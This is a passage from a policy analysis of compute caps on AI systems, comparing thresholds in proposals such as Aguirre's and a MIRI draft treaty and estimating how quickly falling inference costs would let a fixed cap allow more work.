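*Article II*, part of a draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out such a threshold in detail. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, so 16 of them come to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The draft adds up the rated capacity of all chips that share a site, have fast connections or work together. It therefore counts chips in one building together even if they run unrelated jobs, whereas Aguirre's definition would not.

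| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licence, report or monitoring above | Rough size of the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 H100s |
| ControlAI | No limit on speed | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 H100s |
| MIRI | No limit on speed | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 16 H100s |

### Operations performed or rated speed

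Slow memory can keep a system well below its rated peak, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, therefore include utilisation in their formula for training:

operations = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × time × utilisation.

They put utilisation at 20% to 60% for large training runs. If inference ran at 30%, a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would allow about 100,000 H100s if it applied to rated speed, and about 330,000 if it applied to the operations actually performed each second.

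The choice of cap also affects how many more tasks a capped system can complete over time. In the invented example at the start, a task needed half as many operations in the second year, and utilisation rose from 20% to 32%. Under a cap on operations performed, a system could complete twice as many tasks. Under a cap on rated speed, it could complete 3.2 times as many, rising from 50,000 per second to 160,000. On a log scale, the gains that raise output under the rated-speed cap account for 72% of the fall in price, compared with 43% under the cap on operations performed.

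Better hardware can have the same effect. Hardware performance on agent tasks improved about 1.8× in a year per unit of computing power, mostly because of larger memory and better links between chips. A cap on rated speed would have allowed all of that gain, while a cap on operations performed would have prevented most of it.

Rated speed is much easier to check than the number of operations performed, because an inspector needs only a list of the chips and their specifications. Counting operations requires meters or reports from the operator. *Keep the Future Human* proposes starting with quarterly good-faith estimates and working towards cryptographic proof of the FLOP and FLOP/s behind each output.

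### Numerical precision

The law also has to specify whether a low-precision operation counts as much as a high-precision one. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all operations equally. They reason that models trained with the same number of operations at different precisions differ only slightly in ability. Aguirre prefers to convert all operations to 16-bit equivalents.

Quantisation does not change the count if a cap counts every operation equally, whatever its bit length. If operations count in proportion to their bit length, moving a model's arithmetic from 16 bits to 4 lets it produce four times as many tokens under a fixed cap. Hosts can make this gain only once, but it equals about 14 months of progress at 3.2× a year.

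The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this effect in its training limits. It counts operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using numbers shorter than 16 bits never lowers the count, and using longer ones raises it.

For clusters, the same treaty multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A GB300 that performs 15 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers counts as 3.8 H100s, so five would exceed the threshold of 16 H100s. If the treaty ignored bit length and compared this speed with the H100's 16-bit speed, one GB300 would count as about 15 H100s and two would exceed the threshold.

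It is easy to mix up numerical precisions, as Aguirre does when he equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The H100 figure matches that chip's 16-bit speed, but a B200 approaches 10¹⁶ FLOP/s only with 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits it reaches about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the threshold would be closer to 440 B200s.

### Causes of falling prices under each counting rule

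The table shows how each cause of falling prices affects the amount of work a fixed cap allows.

| Cause of the lower price | Operations performed, all equal | Operations performed, weighted by length | Rated speed of installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer active parameters | Loosens | Loosens | Loosens if each chip produces more tokens |
| Sparse attention | Loosens | Loosens | Loosens if each chip produces more tokens |
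| Fewer tokens per task | Loosens | Loosens | Loosens |
| Reuse of stored prompts | Loosens | Loosens | Loosens |
| Quantisation | No effect | Loosens if the arithmetic itself uses shorter numbers | Loosens if each chip produces more tokens |
| Larger batches and better scheduling | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Loosens |
| Better memory and links at the same peak speed | Little effect | Little effect | Loosens |
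| Speculative decoding | Usually tightens | Usually tightens | Loosens if the chips have idle capacity |
| Cheaper chips | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Thinner margins | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Speculative decoding performs extra operations to reduce memory reads. A host that adopted it could therefore produce fewer tokens under a cap on operations performed but more under a cap on rated speed. DeepSeek's compressed attention could have the same effects.

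Cheaper chips and thinner margins only change who can afford to reach the cap. At $2 per H100-hour, 100,000 H100s cost about $1.75 billion a year. Halving the rent would cut that to under $0.9 billion.

### From the price trend to operations

We can estimate how quickly a cap loosens by starting from the MIT price trends for the best-value models, which are 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7× on Mock AIME. Removing changes in margin and applying the published correction for cheaper chips reduces these rates to 3.2× and 3.3× a year.

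The remainder is the yearly fall in price that neither margins nor cheaper peak speed explains. Some of it comes from serving gains, such as larger batches, that don't reduce the number of operations, and nobody has measured how much. The estimate therefore divides the remainder by an assumed 1, 1.5 or 2 to remove that part. Dividing by 1 assumes that the whole remainder comes from performing fewer operations, and dividing by 2 assumes that serving gains alone would have halved the price each year.

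These divisors are assumptions, but the earlier evidence on chips and software roughly indicates their size. The published correction uses growth in peak speed per dollar of 1.43× a year, but the mix of chips sold during the MIT period improved by about 1.8×, so another 1.26× has to be removed. Multiplying this by software gains of 1.1× to 1.6× a year gives a total of 1.4× to 2.0×, so divisors of 1.5 and 2 are more realistic than 1 for a cap on operations performed.

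If operations fall by a factor f each year, a fixed cap allows ten times as much work at the same capability after

years = 1 ÷ log₁₀(f).

The ranges in brackets are calculated from the 90% intervals that Gundlach and colleagues give for the price trends, and don't include any uncertainty in the hardware correction or the assumed divisor.

| Benchmark | Assumed divisor | Yearly fall in operations | Years until a fixed cap allows ten times the work | Share of the original price fall |
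|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) | 2.0 (1.2 to 5.4) | 70% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.5 | 2.1× (1.0 to 4.5) | 3.0 (1.5 to about 100) | 46% |
| GPQA Diamond | 2 | 1.6× (0.8 to 3.4) | 4.8 (1.9 to never) | 29% |
| Mock AIME | 1 | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) | 1.9 (1.1 to 7.5) | 48% |
| Mock AIME | 1.5 | 2.2× (0.9 to 5.3) | 2.9 (1.4 to never) | 32% |
| Mock AIME | 2 | 1.6× (0.7 to 3.9) | 4.7 (1.7 to never) | 20% |

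The central estimates are about two, three and five years. If Roodman's fall of 13× a year were a fall in operations, the estimate would be about 11 months. "Never" means that at the slow end of the interval, the operations needed for a given score don't fall, so the cap would not loosen.

For a cap on rated speed, a divisor of 1 is right even if serving gains were large. Dividing the price trend by the growth in peak speed per dollar leaves the growth in work per rated operation, which such a cap does not limit. With the published hardware correction, the cap would allow ten times as much work after about two years. With the 1.8× rate for chips sold in that period, this would take about two and a half years.

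The few direct counts of operations suggest that the slowest estimate may be too slow. Active parameters in DeepSeek's models fell by 2.2× to 6× a year, depending on the starting date, which would give a tenfold gain in 1.3 to 2.9 years if answers stayed the same length. Assuming, as a guess, that OpenAI's markup was the same on both models, operations on FrontierMath fell 2.0× to 2.5× in eight months, or roughly 3× to 4× a year. But these are favourable examples from two companies.

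The MIT frontier also consists of models that are unusually good value, which probably makes the trend too steep. Among all open-weight models, hardware-adjusted prices on GPQA Diamond rose slightly. But a developer working under a cap would presumably choose one of the most efficient models, so the frontier is still the better basis for this purpose.

Results for agents could differ in either direction. Serving gains were larger on long tasks, so the divisor should be above 2. But agents also avoided many operations by reusing stored prompts, and the MIT figures for GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME include little of that saving.

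A binding cap would change the trend. Today a host has no reason to avoid extra arithmetic if its chips would otherwise sit idle. Under a cap on operations performed, that arithmetic would use up part of a fixed allowance, so developers would probably work harder to reduce operations than they have so far.

Aguirre's separate limit of 10²⁷ operations on training would have the opposite effect. Developers have made inference cheaper partly by using more compute in training, and they could do this only up to the limit. Distillation wouldn't avoid the limit, because Aguirre counts the large model's training along with the small one's.

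### Keeping the cap equally tight

A system at the cap could use a tenfold gain to answer questions more accurately instead of answering ten times as many. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, spending ten times as much at a given date was associated with a rise in score from 75% to about 84%. If spending is a fair proxy for operations, the system could make a similar improvement. We can infer little about superintelligence from this, because nobody knows how many operations per second it would need.

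Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms. In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, he adds that if the computation needed for the most capable systems fell 2.5× each year, as it has for image recognition, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". At that rate, a fixed cap would allow about ten times the work after two and a half years.

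To keep the permitted work constant, the agency would have to halve the cap about every 7, 11 or 17 months, depending on the assumed divisor. An agency that relied on the 13× price trend would halve it about every three months. After two years it would have cut the cap 169-fold, but the operations needed for a task would have fallen by only 2.6× to 10×. Systems at the cap could then do only 1/65 to 1/16 as much work as when the law began.

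Lowering the cap also makes it harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably detect facilities with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 has cooling equipment much like a hospital's or hotel's. Aguirre's cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, so one tenfold cut would lower it to the limit of reliable detection and a second would put it well below that limit. On the central estimates, the first cut would be needed in two to five years and the second in four to ten.

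Better chips would make that problem arrive sooner, because they let the same number of operations per second fit into a smaller building that uses less power. They don't change how much work a cap on operations performed allows. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish this pressure from that of better algorithms, which force the threshold itself down.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most useful missing data are counts of the operations a model performs on a benchmark. Two counts for the same score, taken a year apart, would show directly how much a cap on operations had loosened, without correcting for margins, chips or serving software. Gundlach and colleagues call on evaluators to publish price and resource data with their scores, but only the developer of a closed model can supply its operation count.

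Drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked developers to report a benchmarked amount of computation used for inference. But under the code's *Model Documentation Form*, regulators receive the information meant for them only on request, so such figures would not automatically become public.

Aguirre's reporting scheme would have developers estimate the energy and money needed to produce each output, as well as FLOP and FLOP/s. Dividing the money by the operations gives the cost per operation, so regulators could see how much of a fall in cost came from fewer operations and how much from cheaper ones.

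Developers would need a common method for these counts. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 training runs in which hardware-based and parameter-based estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. At 3.2× a year, that is about three and a half months of progress, so switching methods between reports could obscure much of a year's change.

Token counts would help even without operation counts, if evaluators recorded them every month. Monthly records would show whether a developer had changed how long its model reasons, which can't be determined from Zhu's single measurement per model. They would also include models that set a price record and then left the market. For open-weight models, anyone could estimate the operations per task from the token counts and the published active parameter count.

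Repeated tests of the same model on the same chips, at the same required response speed, would replace part of the assumed divisor with a measurement, because any rise in output would come from the serving software. The InferenceX benchmark could provide such a series if it kept the same models and chips for several years. If the tests showed a gain of 1.2× a year and nothing else in the remainder needed correcting, the tenfold point on GPQA Diamond would come after 2.3 years. With a gain of 1.6× a year, it would come after 3.3 years.

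The price trend also needs more data. With a divisor of 1, the statistical interval on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.2 to 5.4 years, which is wider than the gap between the central estimates for the three divisors. The interval is based on 35 price points for open-weight models. Halving its width on a log scale would take roughly four times as many independent points, and repeated prices for the same few models would not count as independent.
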